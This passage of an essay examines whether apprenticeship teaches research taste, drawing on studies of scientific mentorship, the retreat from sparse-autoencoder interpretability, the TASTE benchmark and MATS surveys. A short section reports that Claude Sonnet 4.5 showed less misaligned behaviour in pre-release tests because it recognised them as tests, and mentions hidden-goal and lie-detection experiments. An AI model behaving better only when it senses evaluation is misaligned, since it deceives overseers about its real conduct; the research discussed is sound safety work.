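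Kuhn's argument also works best in a field that agrees on what to expect. He pointed out that students of light before Newton belonged to competing schools, and he thought the lack of a shared tradition had held their subject back. Alignment is closer to that state, as the dispute over DeepMind's SAE results showed. Kantamneni and Engels could see so clearly that SAEs failed at probing because they took their exact expectations from ordinary machine learning, where people know how well a simple classifier should do. A fellow trained only in the SAE agenda, who judged success by reconstruction scores, might have seen nothing wrong.

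Kuhn added that the profession as a whole has to combine tradition and innovation, but that an individual scientist doesn't have to do both. If so, a field could let most newcomers extend existing agendas, as long as it also kept a few people who had trained elsewhere and whose ideas others would consider.

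## What happens to scientists who stay close to their advisor's topics

Krebs and Zuckerman's laureates described their own training from memory, and it had worked for all of them. Databases that link advisors to their students, and both to their papers, now let researchers compare thousands of ordinary careers. In biomedicine, new professors who stayed close to their advisor's topics did better over their first ten years than those who had moved away. But in a study of four sciences, the people who went on to win prizes had tended to leave their mentor's topics. Both studies measured success rather than good judgement, which is much harder to count.

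### Measuring closeness

Topic overlap is a measure of how far a junior scientist's papers share subject matter with the advisor's. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, calculated it from the words in abstracts. They gave a word more weight if it was common in one abstract and rare in others, and condensed the weights for each abstract into 400 numbers. They then averaged these over each person's papers, leaving out any that the pair had written together. If a is the advisor's average and b is the trainee's, their similarity is

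cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two people write about the same things in the same proportions and near 0 when they have little in common. With two topics instead of 400 numbers, an advisor who writes mostly about SAEs and a little about probing might be at (4, 1). A student at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.997, and a student at (1, 4) only 0.47.

Topic overlap measures subject matter rather than framing. Kantamneni and Engels questioned a central premise of the SAE agenda, but their paper would count as close to it because it uses the same vocabulary throughout. A newcomer who assumed that every network contains a dictionary of concepts and looked for one in a protein model would count as more distant, despite questioning nothing. Even a perfect study of topic overlap would therefore test the critics' worry only indirectly.

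### The first ten years

The best evidence for staying close comes from Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*. They followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained under 5,632 advisors in the United States between 1985 and 2009 and then became professors with their own laboratories. Over the next ten years, scientists whose topics overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win an R01, the standard US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for a single research project, and they won more of these grants and more money. They also published more papers, received more citations and had more papers among the most cited. These results count against the common advice that junior scientists should differentiate themselves from their advisor.

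Overlap had no relationship with how disruptive the scientists' early work was. A common index of disruptiveness looks at later papers that cite either a given paper or the older work in its reference list. If i of them cite only the paper, j cite both, and k cite only the older work, the index is

(i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper with i = 60, j = 20 and k = 20 scores 0.4, because most later authors treat it as a new starting point. Swapping i and j gives a score of −0.4, because most later authors still cite the work that came before it. Papers by scientists who stayed close to their advisor's topics did not score lower, which suggests that staying close didn't confine them to adding details to the advisor's work.

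The result for citations may be less secure than the one for grants. An earlier version of the analysis covered 15,271 scientists who trained between 1972 and 2009. In that version, Ding and colleagues found the same link with funding and publications but only weak evidence of a link with scientific impact.

Staying close to an advisor's topics might help trainees pick up more of the advisor's tacit knowledge, or it might let them benefit from the advisor's reputation. If reputation were the reason, staying close should help most when the advisor is famous. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing scientists who had the same advisor. They also looked at what happened when an advisor won a major award, which raises the advisor's status without changing anything the trainee learned years earlier. In both tests, closeness instead helped less as the advisor's status rose. After further tests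 in fields of differing maturity, the researchers concluded that tacit knowledge accounted for most of the benefit.

These tests are better evidence against reputation as the explanation than for tacit knowledge. Closeness to a famous advisor might also help less because readers credit the advisor for the trainee's results, or because the two compete for the same discoveries. The published abstract mentions suggestive evidence that competition and the need to appear independent limit the benefit. Tacit knowledge could also mean several things. A trainee who stays close may have learned how to choose a problem, or only a lab technique, such as how to keep a particular kind of cell alive.

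A more serious weakness is that everyone in the sample had already become a professor. Suppose 1,000 trainees stay close to their advisor's topics and 1,000 move away, and half of each group are strong scientists. Hiring committees like signs of independence, so they hire 40% of the strong trainees and 20% of the weak ones who moved away, but only 30% of the strong trainees and 5% of the weak ones who stayed close. They hire 300 people who moved away, of whom 67% are strong, and 175 who stayed close, of whom 86% are strong. A study of these professors would find that staying close correlates with success, even though it taught the trainees nothing and made it harder for them to get a job. The bias could instead favor moving away, if doing so is so risky that only the strongest people who try it become professors.

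Grants are also an awkward measure in a dispute about framing. The scientists who review applications and know an advisor's topic best are likely to share some of the advisor's assumptions, so they may think a question from that agenda is obviously worth asking. A trainee who accepted the advisor's framing would do well with such reviewers, whether or not the trainee had examined it.

### Prizewinners who moved away

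Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied much longer careers. They traced 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. A protégé counted as successful after winning a scientific prize or joining the US National Academy of Sciences, and as a superstar after doing both and ranking in the top quarter of their field for citations.

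The study mainly tested whether mentors matter at all, given that good mentors attract good students. It put mentors into groups of six who looked alike on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year when one of the six won a prize. After adjustment for other factors, the future prizewinner's protégés were about twice as likely to win a prize as the other mentors' protégés. Both sets of protégés had got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. This is much better evidence than a count of laureates' students, but it isn't decisive, because a perceptive student who met all six mentors might have noticed something that the 11 measures missed.

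Protégés were also more successful if their topics differed from the mentor's and if they wrote a small share of their papers with the mentor. According to the regression table, the odds of winning a prize were less than half as high for protégés who wrote 40% of their papers with the mentor as for those who wrote 10% (odds ratio e^(−2.77 × 0.3) ≈ 0.44). The smaller effect given in the article's text would make the ratio about 0.64.

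Ma and colleagues also appeal to tacit knowledge. They suggest that protégés learn how to select problems and frame questions, and can then apply these skills to topics of their own. So tacit knowledge is supposed to explain both why scientists who stay close to their advisor's topics win grants and why those who move away from them win prizes. It may well explain both, but neither research team measured it, and Ma and colleagues say that future research should.

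Matching mentors doesn't help much with the finding about topics, because it didn't pair protégés who left their advisor's topics with similar protégés who stayed. The share of a protégé's papers written with the advisor is also partly a result of success. Suppose two people each write ten papers with their advisor and then stop collaborating. One leaves research after 20 papers in total, and the other writes 200. Their shares are 50% and 5% even though they broke away at the same time, and the second is far more likely to win a prize. A long career also gives people more time to move into new topics. Ma and colleagues adjusted for the protégé's citations, which probably removes some of this problem but not all of it.

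Looking at joint papers year by year is a better approach. Ariel Rosenfeld tried it after his head of department reprimanded him for publishing with his former advisor. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) grouped 3,401 computer scientists by the share of each year's papers they wrote with their advisor. All had kept publishing for at least five years after their PhD. About 57% stopped writing with the advisor almost at once, 34% tapered off over roughly five years, and 9% kept writing with the advisor. The groups' average h-indices were 24, 22 and 20 (an h-index of 24 means having 24 papers with at least 24 citations each). Only the lead of those who stopped at once was statistically significant. Among people who had published for at least ten years, the averages were 38, 36 and 32, but the last group had only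 30 people.

The same article also compares people by the share of all their papers that they wrote with their advisor. Those with a share of 40 to 49% scored 61 to 71% lower on citation measures than those with a share under 10%. In the year-by-year comparison, the h-index of people who kept writing with their advisor was only about 17% lower than that of people who stopped at once. Much of the larger gap may arise because people who publish a lot tend to have written a smaller share of their papers with any one coauthor, including their advisor.

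Rosenfeld and Maksimov recommend that young computer scientists stop collaborating with their advisors as early as possible. But those who stopped right after graduating were already more independent as students, writing 49% of their papers with their advisors, compared with 69% for those who continued. Whatever made them independent could also have made them successful. Scientists who continue can succeed too. Zhu Han, one of the article's examples, has written almost 50 papers with his advisor since graduating and has been among the most cited 1% of scientists since 2017. A scientist can also stop writing with an advisor and still extend the advisor's agenda for decades.

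### Learning from two mentors

Liénard and colleagues studied 18,856 biomedical scientists who each had a PhD advisor and then a second mentor as a postdoctoral researcher. They counted a scientist as continuing in academic research if that scientist had gone on to train at least one student or postdoc, and 60% had not. Compared with those who didn't continue, the scientists who did had written papers more like those of both their mentors, but their two mentors had been less like each other. In a statistical model that accounted for other factors, having dissimilar mentors and writing papers like the postdoctoral mentor's still predicted continuing, while resemblance to the PhD advisor added little.

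Liénard and colleagues think the trainees who did best had connected two areas of research that seldom met, which requires staying fairly close to both. They call this intellectual synthesis. Their data include people who left academic research, so the result doesn't come from looking only at those who became professors, and it again links closeness to a mentor with doing well. However, a trainee who took an excellent research job at a company would count as having failed. The data also come from a crowdsourced website whose coverage is best for neuroscience and recent American researchers.

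Adding a mentor with a different intellectual background may make a student's career riskier. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and measured success by how many PhD students they later supervised. Having several supervisors helped, but scientists whose supervisors were intellectually diverse were more likely both to supervise many students and to supervise none. Those odds might be better for a field that badly needs a few new agendas than for a student who needs a job.

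### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers looked at different career stages. Ding and colleagues stopped ten years after people became professors, whereas Ma and colleagues counted prizes that may come much later. For about ten years after graduating, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than other protégés, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, but they then overtook them. This reversal concerns who the mentor was, so it doesn't prove that people who leave a mentor's topics eventually catch up. But it does show that the group ahead after ten years can later fall behind. Moving to a new topic also takes time at the start, so a short study will include the lost time and miss some of the benefit.

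Grants and prizes also reward different things. A grant panel looks for projects that are likely to work, and a scientist who knows the advisor's methods and has early data from the advisor's laboratory can make a convincing case. But a prize committee wants to recognize whoever opened up the line of research, and that may be the advisor. Staying close to the advisor's topics could therefore help a scientist win grants at 35 and hurt their chances of a prize at 60, even if their judgement hasn't changed.

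The best choice of advisor may also depend on the type of success a student wants. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that students of early-career advisors published more and received more citations, but students of late-career advisors did more disruptive work. The advantage in publications and citations shrank but didn't disappear when the analysis accounted for the advisors' own publication records.

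It may also be best to move some distance from a mentor's topics, but not too far. *Exaptation* (2024) found that mentees had the most long-term impact at a moderate distance from their mentor's research, and less when they were closer or farther away. If that is right, a study can find that people who stayed closer did better if most of its sample had moved too far, or that they did worse if most had stayed too close.

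*Exaptation* also reports that mentees tend to move into topics that the mentor has worked on but doesn't dominate, while exploring new ones. This was especially common among mentees who went on to outperform their mentors. For a newcomer on an SAE team, such a topic might be the simple probes that the mentor uses only as a baseline. Writing more papers with the mentor was associated with lower impact, and working with the mentor's former collaborators with higher impact. These findings fit the view that newcomers should start inside an agenda and gradually leave it. But the mentees chose how far to move, and the most capable ones may have been better at judging how far to go.

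### When students lose their professors

Ideally, researchers would measure what mentors contribute by taking them away from some students and not others, for reasons unrelated to the students. The Nazi government did something like this in 1933, when it began to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. Mathematics lost 18.3% of its professors within two years. Göttingen lost 10 out of 17 and Berlin 5 out of 13, while many other departments lost nobody.

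In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these expulsions to study 690 people who completed mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared changes in students' results between departments that lost professors and those that didn't. He measured department quality by how often other researchers cited the professors' work. The expelled professors had produced 47% of the field's citation-weighted output, so quality fell sharply in some departments.

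A fall of one standard deviation in quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It reduced the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and the chance of receiving any citations by 16 points, from an average of 30%. According to Times Higher Education, the careers of students with highly cited supervisors suffered most.

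Zuckerman's interviews could not rule out that great scientists merely choose great students. Waldinger's result is much harder to explain that way, because the students lost their teachers to expulsions based on the professors' ancestry or politics. Students evidently gain something from eminent researchers. A companion study of the same expulsions, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that established professors were no less productive when the quality of their local colleagues fell. Good local colleagues therefore seem to matter mainly to beginners, which fits the idea of an apprenticeship that ends.

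It is less clear what the students lost. *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that local colleagues matter more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside their university. If so, the students may have suffered mainly from losing introductions and recommendations, and their taste may have been unharmed. Waldinger also measured the average quality of a whole department, which is a crude guide to what any one student experienced. In ten departments the average rose because the professors who had to leave were cited less than those who stayed, but the students there still had fewer teachers. The study also doesn't show whether students did better by extending a professor's agenda or by starting their own.

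Even a short apprenticeship can change what people do afterwards. In *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research training at the NIH between 1965 and 1975, comparing those who attended with those who passed the first round of selection but didn't get a place. Those who attended were twice as likely to go into research. The NIH presumably had reasons for its final choices, so the comparison isn't random, but the NIH training is closer to a mentor-led fellowship than a German doctorate is. The difference in careers doesn't show whether the training made people better at choosing research problems.

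### When a leading scientist dies

A senior researcher can also influence people who were never their students. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took the papers each scientist led in their last five years and used an algorithm to find other articles on the same subject. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still alive.

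After a star died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, which implies that the subfield as a whole grew by roughly 5% (0.11 × −20.7 + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ 5.4). The direct estimate is 5.2%, but it is very uncertain. The gap between the two groups also widened over time.

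The extra papers came mostly from scientists new to the subfield rather than the star's established competitors. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in a working paper that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long."

There was little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, since most of those who arrived after a star's death entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Fewer outsiders came when the star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication. Some evidence suggests that outsiders also stayed away from tightly knit subfields and from those with a narrow set of ideas or techniques.

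This supports the critics' view of what an eminent researcher can do to a field, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to an apprentice. Most of the change came from people who had never coauthored a paper with the star, so the star had affected their choice of problem without teaching them anything. The former coauthors may have published less because they had lost a colleague with money and a laboratory, rather than because they lacked ideas. Counts of coauthors' papers don't show whether the star's former students changed their questions after the death, which would be more telling. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences structured differently from the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields.

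### Career success and independent judgement

Scientists can succeed without independent judgement, or have it and not succeed. Suppose a newly appointed professor compares her advisor's agenda with three others, decides that it is still the best, and stays. Her topics will overlap heavily with her advisor's even though she chose them for her own reasons. A colleague who leaves the same agenda because everyone is talking about another one will have low overlap, but may have exercised no judgement. The databases don't show this difference because they list the papers people wrote, not the projects they turned down.

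Citations are a poor substitute for that missing information. They depend on how well a researcher did the work, how much equipment and help they had, and how many people work on the subject. If every interested researcher cites a result once, a minor result that interests 1% of a field of 5,000 gets 50 citations, while an important one that interests 40% of a field of 50 gets 20.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing each paper with others from the same field and year, as *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* does. But the correction also removes part of what we want to measure. A scientist who sees that a field has run out of good questions and moves to a better one has perhaps made the most valuable choice of problem in their career. If they were average in the old field and are average in the new one, their corrected score won't change.

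Citations and grants are more useful for ruling out strong claims. If years of extending an advisor's agenda left most people unable to find worthwhile questions, the biomedical professors whose topics overlapped most with their advisors' should have started to fall behind within ten years, when they had to run their own laboratories. Ding and colleagues would have seen signs of this unless hiring had filtered out nearly everyone affected. Critics can still make the weaker claim that these professors found good questions only in the areas where their advisors had taught them to look. Such professors would keep winning grants and citations as long as the rest of the field valued those areas. Alignment researchers don't agree on which areas are valuable, so success with one group of reviewers is weaker evidence in alignment than in biomedicine.

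Disagreements between an apprentice and a mentor are a better test of independent judgement than whether they work on the same topic, but papers seldom record them. A publication database would show that Candace Pert and her advisor, Solomon Snyder, published together on the same topic, but not that they disagreed.

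## How far a mentor's judgement can be trusted in alignment

Pert found out within days whether she or her advisor was right about the opiate receptor, because the experiment would either work or fail. Most choices of problem in a mature science take longer to judge, but eventually a drug fails in trials, or other laboratories build on a result or can't repeat it. Alignment researchers mostly want to know whether today's work will make much more capable AI systems safe, and nobody can check that until such systems exist. A mentor may have spent ten years choosing alignment problems without learning whether most of the choices were good.

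Senior researchers also disagree about what the problem is. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their DeepMind team now prefers work with a clear route to making advanced AI go well, ideally within about ten years. Ngo objected in the comments that this reasoning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for. He worried that the next generation would give up on fundamental progress before they knew what they were giving up on. Shah replied, and Nanda agreed, that some people believe many modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens that way. A newcomer who trained with Ngo would learn a different view of what alignment research is for than one who trained with Nanda, and neither newcomer could run an experiment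 this year to find out which view was right.

### What researchers can test quickly

Some parts of the field do have quick tests. Nanda and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a second team tries to discover it. A researcher who thinks they understand why a model deceives people can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, then make the change. DeepMind could test whether its classifiers for harmful requests caught new kinds of jailbreak. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many of those features SAEs found, which was 9%. Weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, also has a clear score, which is how well a strong model performs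 after learning from a weaker one.

A mentor who has run dozens of classifier experiments has seen many of their own predictions fail, so their opinion on whether a new classifier will beat a simple one is probably worth a lot.

Knowing whether a test measures the right thing is harder. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that flags a lie only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss all models that lie more carefully. Something similar happened in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed its internal signal for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. Anyone who had chosen projects by the original score would have been misled,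 even though the feedback was quick and clear.

Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success on the task would convince you that you were closer to the goal. That is a good question, but answering it takes a kind of judgement nobody has been able to test.

### How long a biased mentor stays useful

Suppose a newcomer wants to know how valuable a class of problems is on a ten-point scale, say the search for better ways to train SAEs. Averaging the mentor's ratings shrinks their random error, again with a standard deviation of 2, but not the fixed error b that they share. After n ratings the mean squared error is

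b² + 4/n.

With b = 1.5, this is 6.25 after one rating, 2.65 after ten and 2.29 after a hundred. It never falls below 2.25.

The newcomer can also learn from finished projects. Suppose these have no shared error, but luck and clumsy execution make each one a noisier guide than a rating, with a standard deviation of 3. The mean squared error after m projects is then 9/m, which is 3.0 after three projects and 2.25 after four. Six of the mentor's ratings are slightly more accurate than three projects. But four projects are as accurate as any number of the mentor's ratings could ever be, and five are more accurate.

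The newcomer can use both sources. If they don't know which way the mentor leans, they should give more weight to the one with the smaller error. The table assumes 100 ratings and two projects a year.

| Time | Mentor's ratings only | Own projects only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.29 | 4.50 | 1.52 |
| 2 years | 2.27 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 5 years | 2.26 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

In this model, the mentor's opinion carries about as much weight as four of the newcomer's own projects (9/2.25), whether the newcomer hears a hundred of the mentor's ratings or a thousand. After one year the newcomer should give the mentor's opinion about two thirds of the weight, and after five years a little under 30%. This is roughly Shah's advice to defer first and trust oneself later, except that the change is gradual and starts with the first finished project.

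The assumption that projects have no shared error matters a great deal, and it may well be false in alignment. A newcomer who has learned from the mentor to judge SAEs by reconstruction will judge their own projects the same way. If their results have the same fixed error as the mentor's ratings, the mean squared error after m projects is 2.25 + 9/m, or 3.15 after ten, which is worse than listening to the mentor alone. To do better, the newcomer has to measure their work against something outside the mentor's framing, as Kantamneni and Engels did with ordinary classifiers.

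The formula for raters with correlated errors also applies to the fixed errors of several mentors. If each mentor's fixed error is typically 1.5 points, averaging the opinions of four mentors with independent errors reduces the squared error from 2.25 to about 0.56, and their combined opinion is worth 16 projects. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the squared error falls only to about 1.91 (2.25 × (0.8 + 0.2/4)), so their combined opinion is worth fewer than five projects, and adding more such mentors could not raise it above five.

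Nobody knows how correlated alignment mentors' judgements are, but the correlation could be high if Wentworth is right that the field selects for people who work on easy problems.

### How often experienced researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark published on 28 August 2026, offers some evidence about how much taste alignment researchers share. It tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, which requires human judgements for comparison. Hasan Baig did the work as an Anthropic fellow, so the benchmark came out of an apprenticeship.

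The study started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three, first scoring alone and then revising their scores after discussing disagreements with a partner.

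When scoring alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, which is also how quickly the former MATS fellow thought a mentor could give feedback on an idea. If mentors' quick verdicts are this unreliable, a newcomer who collects 250 of them a year will learn much less than one would expect from so many.

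Mentors may well do better than the ten researchers, since mentors usually rate ideas within their own agenda and can ask the newcomer what a confusing sentence means. Some of the ten had little experience, and some read proposals outside their area. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, was enough to form a considered opinion.

Discussion helped with only some judgements. Researchers who felt strongly confident after talking to their partner agreed 68% of the time with people who hadn't taken part in the conversation. Those with weak or medium confidence still agreed about as often as chance. Researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores without discussion, agreement was 57%. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that researchers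 learned something from each other's reasons that the scores alone didn't contain. That favours Nanda's advice to ask for a mentor's reasoning over just collecting ratings.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers. The AI models they tested matched 41% to 60% of the preferred answers, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

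### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. When two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. If they agree on a share a of the pairs, their average accuracy could be anywhere between

(1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2.

The 53% agreement between researchers working alone is consistent with an average accuracy anywhere from 23.5% to 76.5%, and 77% agreement with anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. So frequent disagreement shows that researchers' taste can't be very accurate, at least at that speed, but frequent agreement doesn't show that it is accurate. If researchers made independent mistakes and did better than chance, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But critics of apprenticeship think that researchers who learned from the same people make the same mistakes.

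Baig and colleagues acknowledged using human judgement as the standard because they had nothing better. They told the researchers to give preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". On their scale, a 5 meant an idea worthy of a mentor in Anthropic's programme, and a 3 meant one typical of a fellow. The benchmark therefore measures how closely someone's taste matches what experienced researchers currently like. A newcomer's excellent idea would probably get a 2 if most mentors would dismiss it.

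The recorded discussions are perhaps more useful than the percentages. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About a third came from misreading the proposal, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work, and a careful mentor could correct these problems in a few minutes. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle many of these disagreements.

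Another 21% came from differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model because it was a simple first step that other work could build on. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred a different idea. Neither really changed their mind after discussing it. An apprentice to either of them would have picked up a preference that no result could correct.

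The AI models' mistakes also illustrate a risk in Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answer. When Baig and colleagues showed models how particular researchers had scored other proposals, the models often just checked for techniques those researchers seemed to like. One model's explanation was that a certain researcher tended to give 3s and marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. A newcomer could learn to predict a mentor the same way, without understanding the reasons for the mentor's habits.

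### An agenda whose leaders lowered their estimate

Senior researchers have publicly lowered their opinion of SAEs, which they had earlier chosen to study. When Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of their SAE research in March 2025, they speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They no longer knew whether the "true concepts" they had hoped to find existed. That September, Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for interpretability was "probably dead". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that had beaten SAEs.

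In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues went further and wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors". They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant. They thought they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, which drew many people to SAEs, they felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped.

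Anthropic's team had the larger ambition of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because such work had become more urgent, as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain.

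A newcomer who joined an SAE team in early 2024 could have heard hundreds of opinions from excellent researchers about which version to try next. Those researchers all assumed that reconstruction was a good measure of progress, so averaging their opinions would not have revealed that it was a poor one. Comparisons with simple classifiers revealed this, and people outside the agenda could have run them at any time.

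Hendrycks had been sceptical of interpretability for years. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he pointed out that he had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the approach's long dominance on excessive reverence for Olah. If he is right about the cause, many mentors were wrong because they deferred to the same person, and asking several of them would have helped very little. But his own record is only one case, and many people are sceptical of many agendas, so it is weak evidence that his judgement is reliable.

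The leaders' later estimate could also be wrong. Smith and colleagues warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared. He and much of the field had believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers would then need a tool like an SAE to separate the concepts. He now thinks they misread the classic evidence, and that in many models researchers can study the neurons directly.

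Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the full ambition deserved more confidence than Nanda gave it in 2025, but researchers were using SAEs to untangle something that wasn't very tangled. Apprentices who copied a mentor's estimate in 2023, 2025 and late 2026 could have ended up with three quite different views.

### What the apprentices kept

Nanda and colleagues believe that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. They mention experience in changing a model's internal activations, investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth, and testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers assessing the value of their own skills may be too generous, but the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports their view. The researchers who found the hidden 8% did so by altering the model's activations. Their best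 method used a direction they got by comparing two prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. Someone who had spent a year on SAEs would still have known how to use this method.

SAEs also remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. When training classifiers, Smith and colleagues used SAEs to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in trivial ways that a classifier could have learned to detect, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect problems like this, so the lasting skill may be the habit of questioning one's data.

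Skill at tuning sparse autoencoders lost much of its value, and fellows who had that skill also had to stop treating a better reconstruction score as a good sign.

Engels, who had tested SAEs against simple classifiers as a MATS fellow, seems to have fared well after the change. He is second of eight authors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But his apprenticeship was among the most successful, and others who spent the same period improving SAEs may have found the change harder.

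Fellows have continued to extend their mentors' tools, including tools other than SAEs. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, had improved the Jacobian lens, a newer method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Checking whether a tool reveals these steps is a quicker and more informative test than reconstruction, but it doesn't show whether reading them will keep a much more capable model safe.

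The skills that lasted were mostly ones that experiments had repeatedly tested. To decide how far to trust a particular opinion, a newcomer can therefore ask the mentor when they were last wrong about something similar and how they found out. A mentor who predicts that a classifier will fail on new jailbreaks can probably describe several classifiers that did, but has no such cases to support an equally confident claim that cataloguing a model's concepts will make it safe.

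## What alignment programmes have produced

MATS has trained more than 500 researchers, and most of its alumni still work in the field. It has surveyed fellows, mentors and alumni since at least 2023, but the surveys mostly cover jobs, papers and self-ratings. Someone can do well on all three without ever choosing a good problem alone, so the surveys are weak evidence on whether extending a mentor's agenda teaches people to choose problems. There is even less evidence from programmes that ask newcomers to find their own framing.

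### What fellows and mentors reported in 2024

MATS's most detailed results on research taste are nearly three years old and come from the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24, who rated themselves on ten-point scales at the start and end of the programme. According to MATS, the average rating rose by 1.93 points for breadth (understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas), 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for the ability to explain how their work would reduce the risks from AI.

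The gain in breadth is slight evidence against the worry that fellows learn only their mentor's view of the field. It may not have come from the mentors, though, because MATS also ran seven weeks of discussions on AI strategy that winter. One former fellow thought the programme could instead reduce breadth, because it had made them concentrate on a few areas and read less widely.

To measure taste, MATS asked fellows how well they could "independently iterate on research direction", for example by updating a proposal or abandoning an unproductive approach. Fellows can do this even when their mentor chose the question. A score of 5 meant a fellow could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find fruitful directions alone. Scores rose by a little under 1.5 points on average.

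MATS had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of this gain the fellows would have made anyway. About a quarter of them said they would otherwise have spent the winter doing alignment research without a mentor, and those people would have learned something too.

A fellow's self-rating can also rise without their judgement improving. Suppose a fellow arrives with no idea what a good SAE project looks like and leaves able to list ten. They will sincerely report that they can now find fruitful directions, even if their mentor is wrong about which directions are fruitful. A fellow who learned how hard it is to choose well might rate themselves lower than before.

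Mentors assessed 56 of the fellows. MATS asked them to forecast what each fellow could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 16% could found a new safety research organisation. They also rated the fellows' research taste 7.2 out of 10 on average, though a mentor may see good taste in anyone who likes the same projects.

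### Papers and pivots

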